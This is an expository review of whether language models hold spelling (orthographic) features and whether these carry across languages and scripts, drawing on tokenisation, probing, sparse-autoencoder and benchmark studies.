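# Spelling features in language models and whether they generalise across languages

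## How spelling can reach a model that reads tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes, and the model works on those instead of reading letter by letter. Even so, researchers have found internal signals, called features, that seem to respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with S. A feature is orthographic if its activation depends on the letters of the text and not on the meaning, sound or language.

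Some of these features are active in more than one language, and it is hard to say what they respond to. A word that contains "sch" also has a pronunciation and a meaning, belongs to a language, and reaches the model as a particular token or sequence of tokens. A feature could respond to any of these properties and still look like a letter detector to someone reading a list of examples that activate it.

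### Tokenisation

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to translation. The method splits every word of a training corpus into characters, counts all adjacent pairs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats these counts and joins for tens of thousands of rounds. The tokeniser later applies the joins to new text in the same order. The paper's toy corpus has four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The first joins produce "lo", "low" and a word-final "er", so the tokeniser splits "lower", which is not in the corpus, into "low" and "er".

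Frequency alone decides that split, even though it happens to look sensible. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, show that the order of the list can change how a string is split. The string "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd" if the join of b and c ranks above the join of c and d, and "ab" and "cd" if the order is reversed.

The same word can therefore split in different places in two languages. When Sennrich and colleagues learned separate lists for English and Russian, the surname Mirzayeva became Mirz|ayeva in English and Мир|за|ева (Mir|za|eva) in Russian. Their system also turned "rakfisk" into "прафиск" (prafisk), adding one letter and dropping another, and they traced the mistake to training pairs whose pieces did not line up.

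Multilingual models usually have one vocabulary for all their languages, so identical strings, with the same capitals and spacing, get identical tokens whatever the language. When a word is split differently in two languages, it is because the spellings differ. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) conjectures that when a word passes from one language to another, it is respelled with letter sequences that were rare in the tokeniser's corpus, so the tokeniser tends to split it at points other than syllable boundaries.

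Tokenisers also split words into more pieces in some languages than in others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that, for a list of 75 words and their translations, Llama-3.1-70B's tokeniser averages 1.39 tokens per word in English and 2.12 in German, while Gemma-2-27b's averages 1.20 and 1.62. So a short piece such as "sch" probably appears as its own token more often in German text than in English text, where common words tend to be single tokens. A feature for that one token could easily be mistaken for a feature for German.

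### Why a token's number carries no spelling

The model receives each token as a number. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) write the vocabulary as the set {0, 1, …, N−1} in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. The model uses each number to look up a row in the embedding matrix, a table of vectors that training adjusts. If "school" is number 2,843 and "Schul" is number 51,207, the numbers don't show that both words start with the same three letters, ignoring capitalisation.

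Kallini and colleagues trained small bilingual models on English and one other language. In one setting, they added a fixed number to every token number in the second language, so that the word "actor" had one number in English and another in Spanish. The spelling did not change. They then fine-tuned the models to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, and tested them on the same task in the second language. Accuracy was 74.6% in Spanish and 69.4% in German when the languages shared token numbers, but 42.7% and 35.0% when they did not. Guessing would give about a third.

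In another setting, the two languages shared only tokens whose meanings differ between them. For the four languages furthest from English (Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili), the model's internal vectors for these false friends were more alike than its vectors for tokens that matched in meaning but had separate numbers. Sharing a number was enough to make the vectors similar. These models are small, and larger ones may have more ways to avoid this problem, but when a feature fires on the same word in two languages, the shared token alone could explain it.

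*SubTokenTest* (2026) describes models as lacking direct access to the characters inside tokens, and links this to their well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry". Some indirect access is possible, since Sato and Sasano, among others, can partly recover a token's letters from its embedding.

### What byte tokens add

Some information about the writing system does come through in one place, the bytes in which computers store text. The usual encoding is UTF-8. *MYTE* (2024) explains that it uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, usually two for a Cyrillic or Armenian letter, and three or four for the scripts of India and for Chinese characters. Many tokenisers run BPE on these bytes instead of on characters. Others start from characters and use bytes only for characters outside their vocabulary. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes the Llama and Gemma tokenisers this way, although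 Llama 3 has since moved to bytes.

A character with no token of its own reaches the model as several tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the example of the letter न in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Its bytes are E0, A4 and A8, and if the tokeniser has not learned to merge any of them, the letter takes up three tokens.

How often characters are broken into bytes depends on the vocabulary. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public text in 33 languages through three tokenisers. With Qwen3.8's tokeniser, the bytes of broken-up characters made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian, 9.8% in Armenian and 45% in Amharic. With MiniCPM5-2B's smaller vocabulary, the Armenian figure was 91%. Byte tokens therefore give a model almost no spelling information in Russian, though they can be most of its input in a script the vocabulary covers poorly.

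These bytes carry more information about the script than about the letter. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, points out that the Devanagari letter MA and the vowel sign I both begin with the byte E0, as do the letters of several neighbouring scripts, including Bengali and Thai. The second byte narrows the range, and only the third identifies the letter. A feature that fires on the opening bytes would fire throughout Hindi and Marathi text without distinguishing one letter from another.

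Bytes also don't link letters across scripts. The letter for the sound "m" is 6D in Latin, D0 BC in Cyrillic and E0 A4 AE in Devanagari. Even letters that look the same have different bytes, such as Latin "c" (63) and Cyrillic "с" (D1 81).

### Features and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, at each token position in each layer. These vectors are called activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) treats each vector as approximately a sum of directions, called features, each multiplied by a strength. There can be far more features than the vector has entries, provided that only a few are active at once.

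To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector in terms of features and then rebuilds the vector from them. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, where a is the activation vector:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first multiplies a by the matrix W_enc, which has one row per feature. This gives every feature a score, roughly how far a points in that feature's direction. The encoder then adds the bias b_enc, which shifts the scores up or down, and applies the function σ, which sets most of them to zero. The result is f, the list of feature activations. A feature "fires" on a token if its entry in f is above zero.

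The SAE's decoder reconstructs the original vector from f. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder sums these columns, weighted by f, and adds a bias to get the reconstruction, â.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make a quantity such as this one small:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The left-hand term measures the error of the copy. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, increases with total feature activity, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. Together they push the SAE towards an accurate copy that uses few features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

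This objective does not specify letters or any other property a person might look for, so someone has to inspect and label each feature afterwards. The pressure to use few features also has side effects, such as feature absorption, where a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over its role.

The choice of σ matters a good deal for weak responses. Three versions are common:

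- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature.
- Top-k keeps the k highest scores at each token position and sets all others to zero, so the number of active features is fixed in advance and the L1 penalty is unnecessary.

Suppose a feature scores 4.0 on "Schule" and 0.6 on "such", which also contains s, c and h but has a u after the s. Under ReLU, the feature fires strongly on "Schule" and weakly on "such". Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, it fires only on "Schule". Under top-k, whether it fires on "such" depends on the other features' scores, so 0.6 may be high enough in one sentence but not in the next. A feature's failure to fire on a partial match is therefore weak evidence that it requires an exact match, at least until someone has looked at the scores before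 σ.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs) from that block's input, rather than reproducing the vector it takes in. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

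### Probes, precision and recall

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as "this token begins with S", collects activations for tokens with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe learns a single direction and a cut-off. Because the probe is trained on labelled examples, it can find information in the model that no SAE feature captures cleanly. It can also find information that the model never uses.

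Precision and recall measure how well a feature fits its label. Suppose the label is "contains sch" and 1,000 tokens in a text fit that label. If the feature fires on 500 tokens and 450 of them contain "sch", its precision is 450 out of 500, or 90%, and its recall is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 60%.

Precision and recall both depend on the activation threshold and the label. Counting only strong activations usually raises precision and never raises recall. The same feature may have poor recall for "contains sch" but excellent recall for "begins with sch".

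### What a feature that fires on "sch" might track

German "Schule" and English "school" mean the same thing, while Italian "scherzo" means a joke or a lively piece of music. All three begin with the letters "sch", but the German word begins with the sound "sh" and the other two with "sk". A feature that fires on "Schule" could be tracking its spelling, sound, meaning or language. Testing the feature on these and a few more words, such as "Tisch" (German for "table") and "школа" (shkola, Russian for "school"), is enough to separate the possibilities.

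| The feature tracks | Schule | school | scherzo | Tisch | ship | школа |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the letters s-c-h | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| the sound "sh" | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a word part, the German stem "Schul-" | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| the meaning "school" | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| the German language | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

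A feature for a single token does not fit into the table, because its pattern depends on the tokeniser. If "school" is one token and "Schule" splits into "Sch" and "ule", a feature for the token "Sch" fires only on the German word. It would also miss lower-case "sch", which is a different token. Words where the same letters fall inside a longer token, or across two tokens, can expose such a feature, because the feature would not fire on them. When the letters span two tokens, a model that reads from left to right has the full string only from the second token onwards, so a true letter feature could not fire before then.

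A real feature may not match any single row of the table. It might respond to "sch" only in German text, or respond strongly to the letters and weakly to the sound. The table shows which words are worth testing and how little we can learn from "Schule" alone.

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, ran a similar test across languages, using words such as "blind", which means the same in English and German, and "gift", which means poison in German. The models often did worse than chance at telling apart the two meanings of words like "gift", and the researchers conclude that the models rely more on spelling than on meaning. That may be so, but words with identical spelling usually have identical tokens too, so the models could instead be relying on tokens.

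### Two meanings of "generalises across languages"

"Generalising across languages" covers two questions. One is whether a single feature responds to the same letters in several languages that share a script, as when one feature fires on the "sch" in "Schule", "school" and "scherzo". The other is whether a feature also responds to the equivalent letters in a different script. Serbian is a clean test case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The spellings "škola" and "школа" are the same word, with the same sound and meaning, but share no characters.

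A feature that responds to letters should activate across all the languages that share a script and stop activating when the script changes. If a paper calls a spelling feature "multilingual" because it activates on both Latin and Cyrillic text, that result is, if anything, evidence that the feature doesn't represent spelling.

Both results are needed, and even together they leave room for doubt, because languages that share a script also share tokens. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), which covers eight languages, predicts high token overlap in ordinary spelling only for English and Spanish, and more overlap among similar languages once the text is in Latin transcription or phonetic symbols. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) reports that an existing measure of overlap predicts how well a model's abilities transfer between languages that share a script, but works less well across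 scripts, for instance for Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related. A feature for a common token would therefore work in several Latin-script languages but not in other scripts, which is also how a feature for a letter should behave. Telling the two kinds of feature apart requires words that put the same letters into different tokens.

A feature that is active on both "škola" and "школа" cannot depend on the particular characters. It may track the sound, the word, its meaning, or just the fact that the text is Serbian. A model may also learn which letters correspond, so that "š" and "ш" activate the same feature. Such a feature would be very hard to tell from one that tracks sound, because the two Serbian alphabets both follow pronunciation and so match almost letter for letter.

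## Probing models for letters

A probe trained on a model's activations can recover many of the letters in a token. Researchers have known this since 2021, mostly from work on English. Few have asked whether a model stores a letter the same way for every language that uses it.

### Letters in token embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe called SpellingBee that spells out a token, starting from only its vector in the embedding matrix. For the token "cats", it has to produce c, then a, t and s, each time using the vector and the letters so far. They trained each probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others.

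The SpellingBee probe was tested on three English models (two sizes of RoBERTa, and GPT-2 Medium) and one Arabic model, AraBERT-Large. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for GPT-2 and 40.9% for AraBERT. It spelled none when given random vectors. Part of this success came from similar tokens in the training set, since a probe that has seen "dog" can easily guess "dogs". When each test token's nearest neighbours and other forms of the same word were removed from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5% respectively.

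The Arabic score may be higher only because AraBERT's tokens are shorter. Itzhak and Levy also suggest that learning spelling helps a model more in a language with so many word forms. Each model had its own probe, so the results can't show whether the models store English and Arabic letters in a similar way.

In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) tested whether the letters in a token can be predicted from its embedding. For each letter, they trained a probe, a small neural network, on the embeddings of equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter. Their headline F1 score for GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters, is 93.7, which they describe as an average over the alphabet. Sato and Sasano concluded from a chart in the same paper that it is the score for z alone. When they ran the test over all letters, GPT-J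 reached 88.0% accuracy, or 84.0% when tokens with and without the letter had the same lengths. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can gain a few points by detecting length.

Kaushal and Mahowald also probed Multilingual BART. The F1 scores were 81.0 for Latin letters, 78.6 for Devanagari, 76.4 for Arabic and 81.4 for Cyrillic, while random embeddings scored between 39 and 52. Sato and Sasano did not recheck these figures. Each score is for a script rather than a language, because the vocabulary does not mark which language a token comes from. The Arabic-script tokens, for instance, may come from Farsi or Malay.

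Each classifier was therefore trained and tested on a mixture of languages. A classifier for Latin "c" could succeed either because the model has one code for that letter or because the classifier combines a cue that works for German tokens with another that works for Spanish ones.

Probes for longer strings need more careful baselines. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a classifier on pairs of GPT-J token embeddings to detect whether one token was a substring of the other, as "ome" is of "some". It scored 86.6, but a classifier given random embeddings still scored 70.0, because a short string such as "en" is a substring so often that the classifier can learn to predict a match whenever that string appears.

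Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, ran a similar test on nine mainly English models and three Japanese ones, and every model scored above 97%. Word2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, also scored above 97%, so the result is weak evidence of spelling knowledge. The test used all possible pairs, very few of which are matches, so a probe that rejected almost every pair would probably have scored well too.

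The test of letter position is more informative. For Llama 2 (7B), a probe identified the letter at a given position in a token 51.4% of the time counting from the start and 41.9% counting from the end. For Swallow-7B, a Japanese model based on Llama 2, the figures were 49.9% and 38.9%. A letter's presence seems to be much easier to recover than its position, and a feature for "begins with sch" needs both.

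Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, compared substrings that are prefixes, suffixes or roots with substrings that are not. They tested models of several sizes on a yes/no substring task. As Sato and Sasano summarise the result, models tend to hold more information about strings that function as word parts than about meaningless ones. So a probe that detects "-tion" well may be detecting a suffix that happens to have a fixed spelling. (The "miracle" of the title comes from *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), which found that models with no access to characters can spell almost perfectly if they are large enough.)

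### Where later letters become readable

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked beyond the embeddings. They gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few examples of spelled-out words and then a single token to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly and Amber-6.7B, the weakest, 58.9%. Each token began a word, had at least five letters and used only the letters a to z. That filter does not exclude German or Spanish words, so the sets probably contain some non-English words, but the paper does not report scores by language.

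The researchers then trained a probe for each letter position. Using embeddings from the three models with large vocabularies, the first-letter probe was correct more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily for each later letter. Yet the same models could write those later letters correctly, so the information had to come from somewhere other than the embeddings.

The paper probes every layer at the point where the model is about to write a letter. With "token: t o" as the input, for example, the probe reads the vector at the "o" and predicts "k". In most models, accuracy rose in the early layers, dropped in the middle, then rose sharply at what the paper calls a breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this layer was a little under halfway through the model. In three of the four models, it was also the layer that drew most heavily on the position of the token to be spelled.

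This is good evidence about how models spell on request, but weaker evidence about how they represent ordinary text, because in the upper layers the probed vector already encodes the next output. A model processing "Schule" in a German news story does not need to prepare to output "c", "h" and "u" in turn.

*SubTokenTest* trained linear probes on the vector at a string's last token in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to recover how many times each character occurred in the whole string. Scores were low at the embedding layer, as expected, since earlier tokens cannot yet have influenced the last one. They rose steeply within two or three layers, then levelled off or declined until about layer 20. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.16 throughout.

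The same probes did better on normal words than on words with typos, and worst on random letters. If the model encoded letters independently of the word, random strings should be about as easy as normal words, although they also tend to split into more tokens. The gap suggests that the probes recover some letters because the model recognises the word. This matters for multilingual text because a model may have learned English words far better than Xhosa ones.

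### How a model can learn letters it never sees

A model could pick up spelling from several kinds of pattern in its training text.

Kaushal and Mahowald point to words that the tokeniser splits in more than one way. GPT-J's tokeniser encodes "dictionary" as a single token after a space but as "d" and "ictionary" without one. It splits the plural into "d", "iction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". All of these appear in similar contexts, so the model benefits from treating them alike. It could memorise each match separately, but knowing the letters would let it match all of them, including splits it has not seen. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated from a sample of training text that a long word like this one appears in more than 200 different tokenisations, counting all its forms and misspellings.

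In a test of the idea with simple word vectors, splitting 5% of words at random instead of in the standard way raised the letter probe's F1 score from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting 50% at random lowered the score to 62.3, probably because the small corpus then had too few examples of each token. The effect is small, and nobody has shown that it is the same size in a large model.

Probes can also use grammar to predict letters. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe can predict "y" when a token behaves like an adverb. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's "y" probe was most confident about were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". Probes given only grammatical categories and types of name averaged up to 61.2, against 49.7 for the control. They did best on "s" and "y" and were barely better than chance on letters such as "b" and "m". Grammar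 therefore explains some, but far from all, of what probes recover.

Training text also contains words spelled out letter by letter ("t h e") and alphabetical lists. Frequent words are the most likely to appear spelled out, so if this were the main source of spelling knowledge, the probe should do better on frequent tokens. If anything, it did slightly worse. Alphabetical lists should help mostly with first letters, but the GPT-J probe found second letters almost as often (94.5%) as first letters (95.2%). Neither seems to be the main source, though this evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from either.

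Sato and Sasano tried to separate these influences by training small models from scratch on English web text. Their main model, a nanoGPT, scored 66.7% on letter presence with an ordinary BPE tokeniser and 61.2% when each whole word was a token. Guessing would give 50%. They then altered the training text:

- When they replaced every token in the vocabulary with a fixed random string, so that "she" always became "wij", the BPE model fell to 53.8% and the whole-word model to 50.0%. The grammar and meaning of the sentences survived this change, but the link between spelling and meaning did not.
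- When they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, the whole-word model again fell to 50.0%, but the BPE model still scored 58.2%.

The text in that second experiment had no spelling rules left to learn, leaving only the tokeniser's list of joins. If the list joins "b" and "c" early, a token that ends in "b" will rarely come right before one that begins with "c". The model's input doesn't include the letters, but the order of the tokens depends on the letters at their edges. To check this, the researchers wrote a list of joins by hand, and a model trained on random letters tokenised with that list scored 62.4%. When they swapped the resulting tokens for random ones of the same length, the score dropped to 50.1%.

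Sato and Sasano also measured the effect of rules about letter order. In English, for example, "ck" usually follows a short vowel and hardly ever starts a word. They cut normal English words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e", and the splits no longer depended on how often letters occur together. The probe scored 80.3% on blocks from inside words and 50.1% on blocks that began a word, a difference they attribute to the letters that come before. The low score for opening blocks is surprising, however, because an opening block also limits what can follow it. Inner blocks also include endings such as "ing", so some of the gap may be due to grammar.

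Meaning and inflection had smaller effects. English has clusters of words, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", that share letters and have related meanings. When the researchers kept words with the same letter pair from appearing in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. Removing inflections from the training text lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing both inflections and endings such as "-ly" and "-ful" lowered it by 3.9.

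### One code or several

Sato and Sasano studied only English, so any claim about how far these sources carry over to other languages is an inference. Some sources depend on tokens that many languages share, and others depend on facts about one language.

| Source of letter information | Example | Likely result in several languages |
|---|---|---|
| Varying splits and typos | "dictionary" and "d" + "ictionary" | Partly shared, where the pieces are the same tokens |
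| Words spelled out | "the" near "t h e" | Shared within a script, because the single-letter tokens are the same |
| The tokeniser's joins | "b" and "c" joined early | Partly shared within a script, if one tokeniser serves all the languages |
| Inflection | English adverbs in "-ly" | Mostly separate |
| Rules of letter order | "ck" after a short vowel | Mostly separate, with some overlap between similar spelling systems |
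| Letters tied to meaning | "slip", "slide", "slope" | Mostly separate, apart from related words |

Single-letter tokens seem the most likely basis for a spelling code shared across languages. If German and Spanish text both contain spelled-out words, the token "c" appears near words containing "c" in both languages, and training could push the representations of all those words in the same direction. English adverbs ending in "-ly" can't provide a similar link to Spanish, where adverbs usually end in "-mente".

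Little in the table would connect a Latin letter to its Cyrillic counterpart. Names and dictionary entries that appear in both alphabets might connect them, but a model could learn from those that two words match without learning that their letters correspond.

A real model is exposed to all of these factors at once, so it could easily end up with a weak letter code shared by languages that use the same script, and stronger cues specific to each language. The effect sizes in Sato and Sasano's experiments can't be used to determine the relative strength of the two, because the experiments used different tokenisers and test words for different factors.

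### Spelling benchmarks in several languages

Benchmarks test what a model can do with letters, not how it represents them internally. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) has twelve tasks in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. Seven are about characters: spelling a word, putting a spelled-out word back together, and finding, inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping letters. The other five apply the finding and editing tasks to whole words in a sentence. The instructions are in English, with examples in the language being tested.

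Llama 3.3 averaged 96.4% in Amharic and 75.2% in English, although it was trained on far less Amharic. On inserting a letter, it scored 97.8% in Amharic and 13.5% in English. The tokenisers split most Amharic characters into about three byte tokens, so the model can identify where each character begins and ends and copy it. In English, it has to recover the letters from inside a token.

Edman and colleagues think a second reason is that models tend to produce real words, and that this tendency is weaker in a language the model barely knows, such as Amharic. To test this, they used a simple cipher to write English in Amharic characters, and the average score rose to 98.0%. When they kept the Latin letters but made the tokeniser split the text into bytes, scores improved on most character tasks but fell sharply on the word tasks, and the average was 39.4%. High scores on a spelling benchmark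 can thus come from the tokeniser separating the characters for the model, so they are a poor guide to whether the model has letter features.

The benchmark also compares results across languages, but similar results do not show that a model uses a common internal representation of letters, since the same tasks can be hard in two languages for other reasons. Across the twelve tasks, English results correlate at 0.96 with German, 0.95 with Spanish and 0.85 with Xhosa, all written in Latin letters. But English also correlates at 0.86 with Russian, and Arabic at 0.92 with Russian, though neither pair shares an alphabet. Edman and colleagues suggest that Arabic and Russian results are similar because the two languages have similar numbers of characters per word and per token. If so, that would also explain much of the agreement between English and German.

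### The missing transfer test

None of these studies trained a letter probe on one language and tested it on another. The multilingual BART study comes closest, but its probes were trained on every language in the mixture. The experiment would not be difficult to run on any multilingual model.

The first step is to train a linear probe to detect a letter, say "b", in English words, and then apply it unchanged to German, Spanish and Xhosa words. Letters such as "b" and "m" are better choices than "s" or "y" because they are harder to predict from English grammar. The test words must not contain any token from the English training set, or the probe could succeed by recognising the token. The test should also exclude loanwords and related words, and words with and without the letter should have the same range of lengths.

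The score also needs something to compare it with. A second probe, trained and tested on German, shows how much letter information is there to find. The share that transfers is then

(accuracy of the English probe on German − 50) / (accuracy of the German probe on German − 50)

If chance is 50%, and on German words the English probe scores 70% and the German one 80%, the English probe achieves 20/30, or about two thirds, of the German probe's gain over chance. A share near 1 would suggest that the model encodes letters the same way in both languages, and a share near 0 that it encodes them separately. But the share could also be low because the model's German vectors are all shifted relative to its English ones, which could make the probe's cut-off wrong even if its direction is right. Researchers should therefore reset the cut-off for each language before concluding that transfer has failed.

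Serbian is written in two alphabets, so it would supply the second half of the test. A probe trained on "š" in Latin-script words should fail on "ш" in Cyrillic words if it detects the character itself. The test set should leave out the Cyrillic versions of the training words, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising the word.

### Readable letters and usable letters

Even a probe that transferred perfectly would not prove that the model has a feature for the letter, because a probe can combine many weak clues, such as word class, length and typical neighbours. Hiraoka and Inui had to use a network with several layers because a linear probe could not extract the letters from the embeddings. An SAE feature is a single direction, so letters that only a non-linear probe can find may not correspond to any feature. Linear probes are a fairer comparison, and researchers use them to evaluate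 SAE features that seem to detect first letters.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Edman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 spelled 96.7% of Russian words correctly, but was right only 59.1% of the time when asked a yes/no question about whether a word contained a given letter.

Hiraoka and Inui found some direct evidence that LLaMA3-8B uses certain neurons when asked to spell. They switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position, and the model's spelling got worse, especially from the third letter onwards.

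The most relevant experiment on ordinary text is by Itzhak and Levy. They trained embeddings until a probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them, then trained a RoBERTa-Large model that started from those embeddings. After 1,000 steps, its validation loss was within 0.01 of the loss of a model that started from random embeddings.

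## Reading features from the text that activates them

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds features that nobody chose in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They usually run a large amount of text through the model, record a feature's activation at every token, and read the passages where the activation is highest.

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a letter-sequence feature through several languages. The closest work is on grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes SAE features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for number, gender and tense that are shared by many languages. Removing only those shared features reduced a grammar classifier to nearly chance across the languages. The direct evidence for letters is public feature pages and a few case studies, most of them made for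 other purposes.

### Dashboards and automatic labels

Many of the public pages are on Neuronpedia, a website with a dashboard for each feature of many open models. A dashboard shows the passages that activate the feature most, the share of tokens on which it fires (its density), and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the feature fires.

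The list of promoted tokens is easy to misread as a description of the text that activates the feature. It comes from the feature's decoder direction, so it shows which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to write next. A feature that fires on "sch" might promote "ule" or "ool", neither of which contains those letters.

Another language model usually writes the label. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method gives this model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the tokens the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method adapts an OpenAI system that lists each token beside its activation. The research group EleutherAI highlights the most active tokens in each example, with an optional minimum activation. *np_acts-logits-general* and EleutherAI's method can easily leave weak activations out of what the labelling model receives.

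### Labels that disagree

Two features from layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, show how little we can conclude from a feature's label. The dashboards for both features use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (about 3.1 million tokens) from the Pile, a collection of mostly English text.

Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 111249, neither with an accuracy score. One is "words starting with specific characters or sequences". The other describes foreign function words (small grammatical words such as "if" and "with") and gives German "wenn", Norwegian "når" and Chinese "这是" as examples.

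If those examples are typical, they rule out a feature for one letter sequence, because "wenn" and "når" start with different letters and the Chinese phrase has no letters. But they don't establish the second label. "Wenn" and "når" can both mean "when", and all three expressions often open a clause, so the feature could be tracking the start of a clause in a language other than English. Testing the feature on foreign function words in the middle of a clause, such as German "mit" ("with"), would help distinguish between these two explanations.

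There may be very few examples. The dashboard rounds the feature's density to 0.000%, so the feature is active on at most 15 of the 3.1 million tokens, assuming the density comes from the same passages.

Feature 86101 is less rare, with a density of 0.090%, or about 2,800 tokens. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, one for "multilingual word endings" and one for accented or language-specific Latin letters. Its promoted tokens include "gewähr", "läm", "estábamos" and "tuvimos", along with some Chinese characters. The first three have accented letters, but "tuvimos" does not. The two Spanish words share the ending "-mos", but the two German pieces look more like beginnings of words than endings.

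Almost all of these tokens are foreign, so the feature may simply respond to non-English text. Such a feature would often fire on accented letters and foreign endings, and each labelling model could have described its examples correctly. Useful examples would be an accent at the start of a word ("über"), a foreign ending without an accent ("hablamos", Spanish for "we speak") and an accent in an English sentence ("naïve").

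Other labels fail simply because they are too vague. Neuronpedia labels a Gemma-3-1B feature "words starting with a letter", which describes nearly every word, but the feature fires on only 0.091% of tokens. It promotes several French and German tokens, such as "faire", "haute" and "dass". Neuronpedia labels a Gemma-3-27B feature "multiple beginnings of words in different languages", which doesn't specify any letters to test.

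A Gemma-2B feature on Neuronpedia has a more specific label, "the letter 's' at the beginning of words", and a density of 0.415%. Roughly one English word in fifteen begins with s, so even if every firing were correct, the feature would miss more than nine tenths of the words that begin with s. Its top promoted tokens are "accla", "affor" and "increa", which are pieces of words like "acclaimed" and "afford". These tokens neither support nor contradict the label.

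The way GPT-2's tokens are written can also lead to wrong labels. Its tokeniser works on bytes and writes them as stand-in symbols, so the Japanese "ゴン" appears as "ãĤ´ãĥ³" in the token list for one feature on Neuronpedia. One labelling model described another GPT-2 feature there as "Arabic characters", while an older one described it as mixed symbols that might come from an encoding fault. The older model probably mistook a script for damaged text.

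That other feature also has two labels, the prefix "pre-" and prefixes and suffixes in general. It promotes "incial", "essional" and "opausal", which could complete "provincial", "professional" and "menopausal", so it may instead mark the first piece of a long word, whatever the letters.

Languages favour different letter patterns, so a feature for a language can easily look like a spelling feature. A feature for French text might promote endings such as "-ique" and "-aire", and someone who saw only those endings might well call it a suffix feature.

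### The Arabic-script feature

In a 2023 case study, Bricken and colleagues did much more than label a feature that fires on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. The feature came from an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a very small one-layer model.

The researchers wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's reading of the examples, so they gave each token a score:

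log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Here s is the token, the top of the fraction is its probability in Arabic-script text, and the bottom is its probability in the whole dataset. A positive score means the token is more common in Arabic-script text than elsewhere. A full stop should score near zero, because many scripts use it. Arabic-script text made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that appears only in Arabic-script text has a ratio of 1/0.0013, or about 770, and a score of about 6.6 (using natural logarithms).

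They then drew a histogram of the feature's activations and coloured it by this score. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% for activations above 5, but only 25% where the feature was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share of Arabic script in the dataset, so the weakest activations are still evidence of Arabic script, although three quarters of them are on other text.

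The feature also did not fire on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five examples of "ال" (al-, "the"), but a second Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those five. When the tokeniser split an Arabic character into two byte tokens, the main feature typically fired only on the second, and a third feature fired on the first.

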